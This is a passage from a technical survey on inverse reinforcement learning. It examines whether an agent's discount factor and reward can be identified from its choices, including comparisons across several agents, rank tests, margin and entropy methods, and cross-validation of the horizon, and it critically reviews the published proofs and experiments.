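Wei and colleagues use a posterior of this form for a related problem. They fix γ and treat both the reward and the agent's beliefs about the transition probabilities as unknown. An agent may choose an action because it values the outcome highly or because it is too optimistic about reaching it. Wei and colleagues claim that a prior favouring accurate beliefs reduces this ambiguity to some extent.

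If the data are informative about γ, the prior matters less as more data accumulate. Suppose an analyst of the three-room corridor again assumes that rooms 1 and 2 have the same reward, has a very broad prior for the weight on room 3, and expects γ to be around 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true value is 0.9. Under a normal approximation to the likelihood, the estimate of γ would typically be about 0.74 after 100 choices in each room, 0.84 after 1,000 and 0.89 after 10,000.

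Where the likelihood is flat in γ, the prior affects the estimate of γ however much data there is. In the four-state example, the answer depended on how large a payoff the observer expected, and the same happens when γ can take any value below 1. For the stationary agent in the three-node example, suppose the analyst considers all values of γ equally likely and gives w a normal prior with mean zero. With unlimited data, the posterior median of γ is about 0.21 if the standard deviation of w is 1, and about 0.65 if it is 10, because patient explanations need large weights, which the narrower prior makes improbable.

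A prior for γ is more useful if it comes from evidence outside the recorded choices. Aguirregabiria and colleagues think large firms' discount factors are unlikely to differ much from what the interest rates on the firms' capital imply. Someone studying wild monkeys has no comparable benchmark.

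## Learning from several agents with different discount factors

Two agents who want the same things but differ in patience will often behave differently, and an observer can learn from the comparison. In the four-state example, suppose the observer knows that the direct step pays 1, but not the reward D for moving to node 2 or the payoff P at the end of the detour. She watches two soft-optimal agents with λ = 1 and known discount factors of 0.9 and 0.1. The first takes the detour 67% of the time and the second 15%, so the log-odds give

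$$D+0.9P-1=0.7,\qquad D+0.1P-1=-1.7$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.8P = 2.4, so P = 3 and D = −1. With only one agent, she would have had one equation and two unknowns.

### Known discount factors

The same comparison works in larger problems. A single policy fits one reward for every choice of state values v, so each agent gives its own formula for the reward. If the reward is the same for both, the two formulas must agree. With T_a v again the average of v over the next states, this means

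$$v_1-v_2-T_a(\gamma_1v_1-\gamma_2v_2)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_2(a|\cdot)}{\pi_1(a|\cdot)}\quad\text{for every action }a$$

The observer knows the right-hand side and both discount factors, so the equations are linear in the two agents' values. Cao and colleagues call a pair of problems value-distinguishing if, when the right-hand side is set to zero, every solution has at least one constant value function. They prove that for such a pair, if some reward fits both policies, the policies determine it up to a constant. Their theorem also covers two agents with the same discount factor whose environments have different transition probabilities.

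It is hard to check that definition directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. With n states, the equations have 2n unknowns, and the usual added constant always remains free. The policies therefore determine the reward up to that constant exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1$$

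where the superscripts mark the agents' environments. If both agents live in the same environment, the test becomes simpler still: stack the differences between the transition rows for different actions, and check that the result has rank n − 1. This is the condition under which a single policy determines a state-only reward when γ is known.

A change of variables shows why. Let x = v₁ − v₂ and z = γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂, so that the equations become x − T_a z = λ log(π₂/π₁). Comparing two actions in the same state removes x. If the stacked differences have rank n − 1, these comparisons determine z up to a constant, and x follows. The first agent's values are then

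$$v_1=\frac{z-\gamma_2x}{\gamma_1-\gamma_2}$$

The smaller the denominator, the more it magnifies any error in the estimated policies. Discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25 give a denominator of 0.7, while 0.95 and 0.94 give 0.01, which makes the same error 70 times as large. Cao and colleagues make the related point that the result is only as stable as the linear system.

They also tried the method on a random environment with ten states and five actions. Given only the policy for γ = 0.95, their optimiser found rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. After they added the policy for γ = 0.25, it recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six starting points, with some numerical error. Rolland and colleagues ran the rank test on 100 random environments with 18 states, and all of them passed. A grid world with 100 states also passed, whether they varied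 the discount factor or the chance that a move goes astray.

Realistic problems can fail the test. If part of the state is the weather, which the agents can't influence, adding a bonus for sunny days to the reward doesn't change their choices, so observing more agents can't show whether they like the sun. Rolland and colleagues prove that any state variable the agents can't influence prevents identification. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, where productivity varies on its own, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. Describing the reward with three known features made it identifiable.

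This kind of ambiguity often doesn't prevent correct predictions of behaviour. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward compatible with the observed agents predicts behaviour correctly in a new environment if and only if observing another agent there would not further narrow the set of compatible rewards. In a grid world with wind, observing four agents under different wind patterns was enough to predict behaviour under other patterns, although the reward remained ambiguous.

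When an analyst estimates the transition probabilities, a tiny error can make a rank-deficient matrix appear to have full rank. For this case, Rolland and colleagues replace the yes-or-no rank test with a threshold that requires the matrix to be far enough from losing rank that estimation error couldn't explain its apparent full rank.

### Two agents with unknown discount factors

All of this assumes that somebody has told the analyst how patient each agent is. If nobody has, the equations for the four-state example become

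$$D+\gamma_1P=1.7,\qquad D+\gamma_2P=-0.7$$

Any two different discount factors now fit. With 0.5 and 0.4, the payoff is 24 and the reward for moving to node 2 is −10.3. With 0.1 and 0.9, the payoff is −3 and the reward for moving to node 2 is 2. The second pair makes the patient agent look impatient, so the comparison doesn't show which agent looks further ahead.

The same is true in every environment if rewards can depend on actions. The equations for x and z don't contain the discount factors, so given one solution, the analyst can choose any other pair of distinct values γ₁′ and γ₂′ below 1, put them into the formula for v₁, and set v₂ = v₁ − x. This gives a new shared reward that still fits both policies. Observing two unrestricted agents in one environment therefore reveals nothing about their discount factors, except that they differ if the policies do.

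In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Jiayu Yao and colleagues study this problem with a restricted reward, which depends only on the state the agent enters. Each agent j then satisfies

$$T_a(r+\gamma_jv_j)-v_j=\lambda\log\pi_j(a|\cdot)\quad\text{for every action }a$$

For fixed discount factors, this is again a linear system, whose unknowns are the reward and every agent's values. With n states, k actions and m agents, the system has nkm equations and (m + 1)n unknowns. Each additional agent adds nk equations but only n unknowns.

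Let Φ be the matrix of coefficients and b the list of log-probabilities. If adding b to Φ as an extra column raises the rank, the equations contradict one another and no reward fits. If the rank stays the same and equals (m + 1)n − 1, exactly one reward fits, up to a constant. But if the assumed discount factors are wrong, that reward may differ from the true one. This is Proposition 2 of Yao and colleagues, and it means that finding a unique reward is no evidence that the assumed discount factors are right.

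The restriction on the reward can make two agents sufficient. Let y_j = r + γ_j v_j. If the stacked transition differences have rank n − 1, each policy determines its own y_j and v_j up to constants. Since the reward is shared,

$$y_1-y_2=\gamma_1v_1-\gamma_2v_2+\text{constant}$$

This is linear in the two discount factors, so it has only one solution unless some combination of v₁ and v₂ is constant. (The argument is a short extension of the published system, not a theorem from the literature.)

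### The grid experiments

Yao and colleagues tested the linear system on three small domains. In the first, which they call the toy domain, an agent at a starting state chooses between three actions:

- going straight to the final state, which pays 10 and succeeds 95% of the time
- going to a stop that pays 6, which succeeds 90% of the time
- going to a stop that pays 7, which succeeds 60% of the time

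If an attempt fails, the agent stays where it is and can try again. From either stop, it moves to the final state and collects the reward of 10. The other two domains are grids. In one, the agents choose between a small reward nearby and a large one far away. In the other, the quick route to a large reward runs along a cliff.

Each domain had three soft-optimal agents with different discount factors. The researchers computed the agents' exact policies, then tried every combination of discount factors from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, about a million in all. In each domain, the true combination was the only one for which a single reward could explain all three policies.

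With only two agents in the toy domain, every pair of different discount factors on the grid was consistent with exactly one reward. The effect of choosing a wrong pair was tested by using each reward to plan in 100 new environments with random transition probabilities and discount factors. For about 40% of the pairs, the resulting plans lost more than half of the achievable value on average.

The result for two agents isn't surprising, because the toy agents have a real choice only at the starting state. The transition differences therefore have too low a rank for the argument above. But this also casts doubt on the result for three. The true discount factors there are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. If λ = 1, the final state pays once, and staying at the start pays nothing, a direct calculation shows that the following explanation reproduces all three policies too:

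| | Truth | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factors | 0.30, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.181, 0.401, 0.896 |
| Reward for the start | 0 | 11.8 |
| Reward for the first stop | 6 | 5.8 |
| Reward for the second stop | 7 | 0.7 |
| Reward for the final state | 10 | 9.1 |

The true combination of discount factors lies on a line of alternatives that runs from about (0, 0.25, 0.81) to about (0.41, 0.59, 1). The grid search missed the others because none of them is on the grid. So in this domain the experiment seems to show only that the true combination is isolated on the grid. A fourth agent would normally rule out these alternatives.

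The results for the two larger domains are more convincing because agents there make choices in many states. Three agents can be enough to identify the discount factors, even with unrestricted rewards. Comparing agent 1 with agent 2 gives one formula for v₁, and comparing agent 1 with agent 3 gives another. If the three value functions and a constant are linearly independent, and the transition differences have rank n − 1, only the true discount factors make the two formulas agree.

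Policies estimated from finite data contain small errors, which make the equations inconsistent at almost every combination of discount factors, including the true one. Real data therefore need a test that tolerates some misfit. The analyst has to decide how much, and a range of combinations will pass.

### The margin method with several agents

For hard-optimal agents, the constraints are inequalities rather than equations. The obvious way to extend Ng and Russell's margin method is to add up the margins of all the agents, subtract the penalty for large rewards, and maximise the result over the shared reward and all the discount factors at once.

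In the toy domain, this method gave the three agents discount factors of 0, 1 and 1, and a reward only for the final state. With γ = 0, the agent that goes straight there has a wide margin, because the stops give no reward. With γ = 1, the timing of a reward doesn't affect its value, so all three routes are worth the same and the other two agents' policies are optimal only as ties. The sum of the margins can still be high, because one agent's wide margin can make up for two margins of zero. The result is consistent with all three agents' behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the second and third agents behave differently.

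Yao and colleagues repair this in two steps. For each candidate set of discount factors, they first find out which comparisons between an agent's action and an alternative could be strict. They do so with a linear programme that minimises the sum of slack variables z subject to

$$\text{margin}\ge 0,\qquad \text{margin}+z\ge 1,\qquad z\ge 0$$

The size of the reward is unlimited at this stage, so the programme can scale up any positive margin until it reaches 1 and needs no slack. A tie always needs a slack of 1. After scaling, the total slack equals the number of ties, so minimising it gives a reward with as few ties as possible.

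If two agents' policies remain tied wherever they differ, the method rejects the candidate, which rules out giving the two agents the same discount factor. Otherwise, it maximises the smallest of the margins that can be positive, minus the penalty, so a large margin for one agent can no longer make up for a small margin for another.

In the toy domain, the repaired method estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1. Under the true reward, the three policies are optimal for discount factors of 0 to 0.43, 0.43 to 0.88, and 0.88 to 1. The estimates are in the right order, but the second falls below its range. Yao and colleagues also found the right order in the other domains, and suggest using the order to judge which agents care more about the short term.

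However, the order of patience depends partly on the rule for choosing a reward. Suppose the reward is −3.8 at the first stop, −6 at the second, −10 at the final state and 0 for staying at the start. An agent with γ = 0.3 then heads for the second stop, one with γ = 0.6 for the first, and one with γ = 0.9 straight for the final state. These are the same three policies as before, but the order of patience is reversed, because the impatient agent delays the worst penalty while the patient one avoids incurring another penalty as well. An analyst who knows that the final state is desirable can rule out this explanation, but can't do so just by watching the agents.

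### Entropy and likelihood with several agents

For a known γ and a linear reward, the causal entropy problem is dual to the discounted likelihood problem, which is easier to solve. With one agent of unknown γ, the two criteria conflict. Theorem 2 of Yao and colleagues gives the corresponding result for several agents with unknown discount factors. If H* is the highest total entropy, G* the optimum of its dual problem, and L* the highest total discounted log-likelihood, then

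$$G^*\ge H^*\ge -L^*$$

and the first two needn't be equal. For them to be equal (strong duality), there would have to be a reward and a set of discount factors such that changing only the discount factors could not raise the Lagrangian, and changing only the reward could not lower it. Take any solution that reproduces the policies and raise one agent's γ slightly. The entropy of that agent's later choices now has more weight, so the Lagrangian rises. No solution that reproduces the policies can therefore meet the requirement.

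Proposition 1 concerns the likelihood. At a solution that reproduces agent j's policy exactly, a small change in the predicted probabilities has no first-order effect on the average log-probability. Only the discount weights matter, and the slope is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\gamma_j}=-\sum_{t\ge1}t\,\gamma_j^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi_j(\cdot|s_t))\big]$$

which is negative whenever the agent's later choices are random. Lowering γ_j therefore improves the score, and the search leaves a perfect explanation for one that may not reproduce the policies at all. (The published proof announces this sign but arrives at the opposite one through a slip. The conclusion holds either way, because it only needs the slope to differ from zero.)

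As with one agent, leaving the log-probabilities undiscounted removes this problem, but the likelihood still can't be used to choose between combinations of discount factors that fit equally well.

Yao and colleagues keep the entropy problem instead. For each combination of discount factors, they look for the best reward and check whether the predicted feature totals match the observed ones within a tolerance. The combination's score is the total discounted entropy if they match, and a penalty that grows with the mismatch if they don't.

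Among combinations that match exactly, this score favours more patient agents, just as it did with a single agent. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the tolerance lets in more combinations than the exact theory would. Their results look like what one would expect from this bias:

| Domain | True discount factors | Estimates from the entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0.30, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 |
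| Near or far reward | 0, 0.45, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 |
| Cliff | 0, 0.20, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 |

Eight of the nine estimates are too high and the ninth is exact. (In the second row, the description of the experiment gives 0.1 for the least patient agent, which doesn't affect the count.) The grid search singled out the true combination in these same problems, so identification in principle didn't lead to accurate estimates.

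The rewards transferred better than the discount factors. In new environments, the repaired margin method lost on average 0.9% of the achievable value in the toy domain, 3.9% in the second domain and nothing in the cliff domain. The entropy method lost 21%, 4% and nothing, respectively. It did poorly in the toy domain because it inferred a wrong reward for the starting state, where the alternative explanation above also differs most from the truth.

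### The cost of the search

Both methods search on two levels. The lower level finds the best reward for fixed discount factors by solving a linear programme in the margin method and a concave problem in the entropy method. The upper level searches over the discount factors, and this problem is neither linear nor concave. A grid with steps of 0.01 has about 10,000 points for two agents, a million for three and 100 million for four, and each point has its own lower-level problem to solve.

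Yao and colleagues therefore use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores found so far and uses it to choose the next combination of discount factors to try. In their tests, the margin method converged within 100 trials and the entropy method within 50, while the full grid would take a million. Running the full grid for the entropy method required too much computation, so they compared the search's score with the true solution's score instead. All the tests had three agents, and it is unclear how well the search would work with twenty.

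### If the agents want different things

Comparing agents helps identify their patience only if they share a reward. Suppose both agents in the four-state example have γ = 0.9, but the payoff is worth 3 to one and only 1/3 to the other. The second agent values the detour at −0.7 and takes it 15% of the time, as would an agent with γ = 0.1 and a payoff worth 3. An analyst who assumes a shared reward will wrongly infer that the second agent is less patient than the first.

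In the clinical setting that Yao and colleagues use as motivation, it would be easy to mistake a difference in rewards for a difference in discount factors. A doctor who takes patients off ventilators early may prioritise immediate progress, or may worry more about complications from the ventilator. Yao and colleagues describe the shared reward as a first step and leave the case where both rewards and horizons vary to future work. If every agent may have its own unrestricted reward, the problem splits into separate single-agent problems, and every discount factor is again consistent with the observed behaviour.

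An analyst can sometimes detect that the agents do not share a reward, because there may be no combination of discount factors under which a single reward fits all of them. This check is stricter when there are more actions. For two agents with unrestricted rewards, ten states and two actions, there are 20 equations, and the unknown values can be adjusted to satisfy up to 19 of them even if the agents' rewards differ. With five actions there are 50 equations for the same unknowns, so a good fit is much stronger evidence that the agents share a reward.

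Another option is to watch one agent in two environments. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing an expert who adapts as the environment changes, though they take γ as known. The idea can be extended to an unknown γ. Let v and ṽ be the agent's values before and after the change, and let T̃_a and π̃ be the new transitions and policy. Since the reward is the same,

$$(v-\tilde v)-T_a(\gamma v)+\tilde T_a(\gamma\tilde v)=\lambda\log\frac{\tilde\pi(a|\cdot)}{\pi(a|\cdot)}$$

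The equations are linear if the analyst treats v − ṽ, γv and γṽ as three separate unknowns. With at least three actions and a sufficiently varied change in the transitions, the equations determine all three up to constants. Since γv − γṽ equals γ times v − ṽ, the analyst can find γ by comparing how the two differences vary across states, provided the change affected some states' values more than others. The analyst no longer has to assume that different people have the same reward function, but the agent's own reward function and discount factor must stay the same, and it must have had time to adapt to the new transitions.

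## Choosing the discount factor that predicts best

An analyst who only wants to predict an agent's choices in states where it hasn't been observed doesn't need the agent's true discount factor. She can try several values of γ, fit a reward for each, and keep the pair that predicts best. Yiqing Xu, Finale Doshi-Velez and David Hsu recommend this approach in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their experiments, the best γ was lower than the agent's true discount factor.

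### Why a lower value might help

If an analyst has seen an agent act in only a few states, many reward functions fit those choices but imply different behavior elsewhere. The discount factor determines how far a mistake in the reward spreads. At γ = 0.99, a misplaced reward keeps 95% of its value five steps away and can distort predictions across a whole grid, while at γ = 0.5 it keeps only 3%. But a low γ also stops a correctly placed reward from improving predictions in distant states.

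Xu and colleagues formalise this by counting policies. Let a reward be admissible if one action in each state has the highest immediate reward, and let Π_γ be the set of policies that are optimal at γ under at least one admissible reward. The 2023 version of the paper requires the highest-reward action in each state to be the same under every admissible reward, so only one policy can be optimal at γ = 0. They prove that Π_γ never shrinks as γ rises. They also construct an environment with n states and k actions where Π_γ contains at least n(k − 1)^(n−1) policies as γ approaches 1, or about 10⁹¹ for 100 states and nine actions. They conclude that a higher γ gives the fitting method more ways to match a small sample by accident.

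### The bound

The expert in their analysis is hard-optimal, with discount factor γ₀ and rewards between 0 and R_max. The analyst knows the transition probabilities and has N recorded choices. The loss is the value her policy gives up compared with the expert's, measured with the true reward and γ₀ in the worst starting state. The proof has three steps:

1. Split the loss into the effect of planning with γ instead of γ₀ and the effect of using the wrong reward. An error in the reward can recur at every step, so it costs at most 2/(1 − γ) times its size.
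2. Bound the error in the reward by the error in the estimated policy. Each action that the analyst wrongly attributes to the expert can shift the reward by up to R_max/(1 − γ).
3. Use a concentration inequality to limit the policy error for N independent choices, across all states and all policies in Π_γ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{n\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{2\delta}}\;+\;\frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}$$

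The square-root term is the estimation error, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The rest is the bias from planning with too low a γ, which disappears at γ = γ₀.

Let h = 1/(1 − γ) and h₀ = 1/(1 − γ₀), and let ε be the square root in the bound. The bound is then R_max(2εh² + h₀ − h). If we treat ε as fixed, this is lowest at h = 1/(4ε), so an intermediate γ is best when ε lies between (1 − γ₀)/4 and 1/4. More data makes ε smaller, and the bound is lowest at γ₀ when ε is below this range and at γ = 0 when ε is above it.

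With γ₀ = 0.99, δ = 0.05, 100 states and 10⁹¹ possible policies, the bound is lowest at γ = 0.58 for ten thousand choices and at γ = 0.96 for a million. It is lowest at the true value only after about 17 million. The bound is also loose. No policy can lose more than 100 R_max here, and with ten thousand choices the bound is still 98.8 R_max. Yet an analyst who watched the expert in randomly drawn states would see all 100 after about 520 choices on average, and would then know the whole policy.

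### Gaps in the proof

The set of possible policies grows when γ goes from zero to a positive value, but not as γ increases further. If a policy is optimal at a positive γ under a reward r, with values V, it is also optimal at any other positive γ′ below 1 under the reward r + (γ/γ′ − 1)V, the same adjustment that worked for state-only rewards. The adjustment adds the same amount to the reward for every action in a state, so the action with the highest immediate reward stays the same and the new reward is also admissible. Xu and colleagues use this construction to move from a lower γ to a higher one, but it also works in the other direction. In the four-state example, even an agent with γ = 0.01 takes the detour if the payoff at the end exceeds 200. The set could grow steadily with γ only under some further restriction, such as a limit on how much larger one reward can be than another.

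The estimation error has a different problem. It counts actions that the estimated policy takes and the expert doesn't. But the estimate copies the expert's recorded choices and leaves unseen states blank, so it never contains such an action, and the error is zero however small the sample. The real danger with few data is that the method selects a reward that predicts badly in unseen states. The proof shows only that some reward consistent with the data is close to the true one. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the error of the reward an algorithm selects may differ from their bound. (A different appendix derives an error threshold that grows with √N, while the theorem has one that shrinks with √N.)

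The trade-off may still exist. Xu and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Nan Jiang and colleagues that a shorter horizon can improve planning when the reward is known but the transition probabilities are inaccurate. *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (2024) studies lowering γ to deal with sampling errors when an imitator learns from a fixed dataset. For IRL, though, support for the trade-off comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

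### Cross-validation over γ

Xu and colleagues split the recorded choices into a training set (80%) and a validation set (20%), then sample 20 values of γ uniformly between 0 and γ₀. For each value, they fit a reward to the training set and compute the optimal policy for that reward and γ. They count the validation states where this policy's action differs from the expert's, and keep the γ with the fewest errors.

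They tested this on four tasks, with ten random environments for each:

| Task | States | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 100 | 1 at each of four goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 225 | 1 at each of six goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 100 | 3 or 1 at each of ten objects, depending on its colour |
| Objectworld-nonlinear | 100 | 1, −1 or 0, depending on the distances to objects of two colours |

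The agent has nine actions and moves at random 10% of the time. The true γ is 0.99. The amount of data is the number of recorded choices, including repeat visits to the same state, as a percentage of the number of states. If the states were drawn at random, a record of 100% would still miss about 37% of them.

One of the two fitting methods is a version of Ng and Russell's linear programme. It drops the penalty on large rewards and requires every margin to exceed a positive minimum. The other, maximum-entropy IRL with a linear reward, has no discounting, so the researchers instead varied the number of steps T, whose true value was 20.

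In all four tasks and at every amount of data, both methods made the fewest errors when γ was below its true value. With little data, errors fell as γ rose, then climbed steeply. With plenty of data, the linear programme made few errors even at small γ, because it could copy the expert state by state. The maximum-entropy method couldn't do this with a linear reward, so it needed a longer horizon. Cross-validation did almost as well as an "oracle" that fitted the reward to all the recorded choices and picked γ by checking every state. Cross-validation also did clearly better than using the true γ.

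The best γ also depended on the amount of data. It was high when data were very scarce, dropped sharply as the amount of data increased, and then rose gradually. Xu and colleagues attribute the high starting point to the need to extrapolate to unseen states. The bound doesn't predict the initial drop, since with a fixed number of policies its best γ only rises with more data.

### How strong is the evidence?

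The procedure searches only below γ₀, so the chosen γ had to be lower than the true one. The comparison of error counts is more informative, but its result could have other explanations.

In the two gridworlds, all goals are worth the same and the expert heads for the nearest one. Apart from the effect of random moves, that is the best plan at any positive γ, so a lower value does almost no harm. Objectworld-linear is a better test. At γ = 0.99, it makes sense to leave an object worth 1 for one worth 3 anywhere on the grid, but at γ = 0.5 only if the better object is at most two steps away.

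The linear programme treats the process as ending in any state without a demonstration, but the process continues for the agent that uses the fitted reward. The later rewards left out of the fit can add up to 99 times the largest single reward at γ = 0.99, but at most equal it at γ = 0.5. This mismatch alone could make high discount factors perform worse. If the demonstrations covered every state, any reward that met the programme's constraints would reproduce the expert's policy exactly at any γ.

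For the maximum-entropy method, the researchers generated new demonstrations for each T while keeping the total number of steps fixed. With 100 steps, there are five demonstrations at T = 20 but twenty at T = 5, so the shorter horizon has four times as many random starting points and its demonstrations probably cover more of the grid. An analyst with a fixed set of demonstrations wouldn't have this advantage.

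Ties are also a practical problem when the validation set is small. With 20 recorded choices, only four are left for validation, so the 20 candidate discount factors can have at most five different scores.

Studies of real behaviour offer some support for short horizons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Barnes and colleagues, whose method RHIP predicts routes at least as well with a ten-step horizon as with an infinite one. The paper also notes that a lower γ reduces the weight of distant rewards but doesn't remove them, so a result about a fixed horizon may not hold for a lower γ.

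The best-predicting horizon can also be the true one. In *RHIP recovers the demonstrator’s planning horizon*, a simulation from the documentation of the econirl software package, agents looked one, two or three steps ahead. In each case, RHIP had the lowest error when its horizon matched the agent's.

### Why the chosen γ does not measure patience

The paper's simulated expert always had γ = 0.99, but the value that predicted best changed with the number of choices the analyst had seen. A γ chosen this way is a good setting for one fitting method and one amount of data, so an analyst shouldn't report it as the agent's patience. The 2023 version of the paper nevertheless describes the time horizon as the expert's "strategic preference" and proposes learning it together with the reward.

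More data won't necessarily bring the best-predicting discount factor closer to the agent's. In the three-room corridor, an analyst who overlooks the small reward in room 2 will find that γ = 0.90 predicts every choice probability correctly, although the agent's γ is 0.81.

She also shouldn't combine the fitted reward with a discount factor from another source. In the four-state example, a payoff of 27 fits the behaviour at γ = 0.1. If she later learned that the agent's γ was 0.9 and kept the payoff, she would value the detour at 23.3 instead of 1.7. This matters for methods that reuse a learned reward in a new environment. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), for example, does this in an environment with its own transition probabilities and discount factor.

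### Holding out a whole environment

Validation can't distinguish between two explanations that imply the same policy. Both give every choice the same probability, so their scores are equal for any split and any amount of data. In the corridor, for example, the explanations with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1 have the same score.

*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) contains a related result for controllers with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Any parameters that match the controller's past actions also predict its action correctly in every state that is a weighted average of observed states, even if some of the weights are negative. The parameters may still be wrong, so correct predictions in those states are not evidence that the parameters are right.

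A changed environment can break the tie between the two explanations. With room 3 locked, they predict different rates of choosing room 2 (50% and 68%), so a typical record of 100 choices would be about 800 times as probable under the correct explanation as under the other.

The analyst can use this to estimate γ. For each γ, she fits a state-only reward to the original corridor, keeps it fixed, and scores its predictions with the door locked. If she knows the original policy exactly, the standard error of her estimate is about 0.22 after 100 choices and 0.07 after 1,000. If she has records from several environments, she should therefore hold out a whole environment instead of a random fifth of the choices. Yao and colleagues likewise used new environments to test rewards learned from several agents.

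The new environment has to change delays or future options whose value differs between the competing explanations. Adding a second direct step worth 1 to the four-state example wouldn't help, because the patient and impatient agents would still value the detour at 1.7. The agent must also have had time to adapt. If it still followed its old policy after someone locked room 3, the analyst could mistake its habit of going to room 2 as evidence of a low discount factor.
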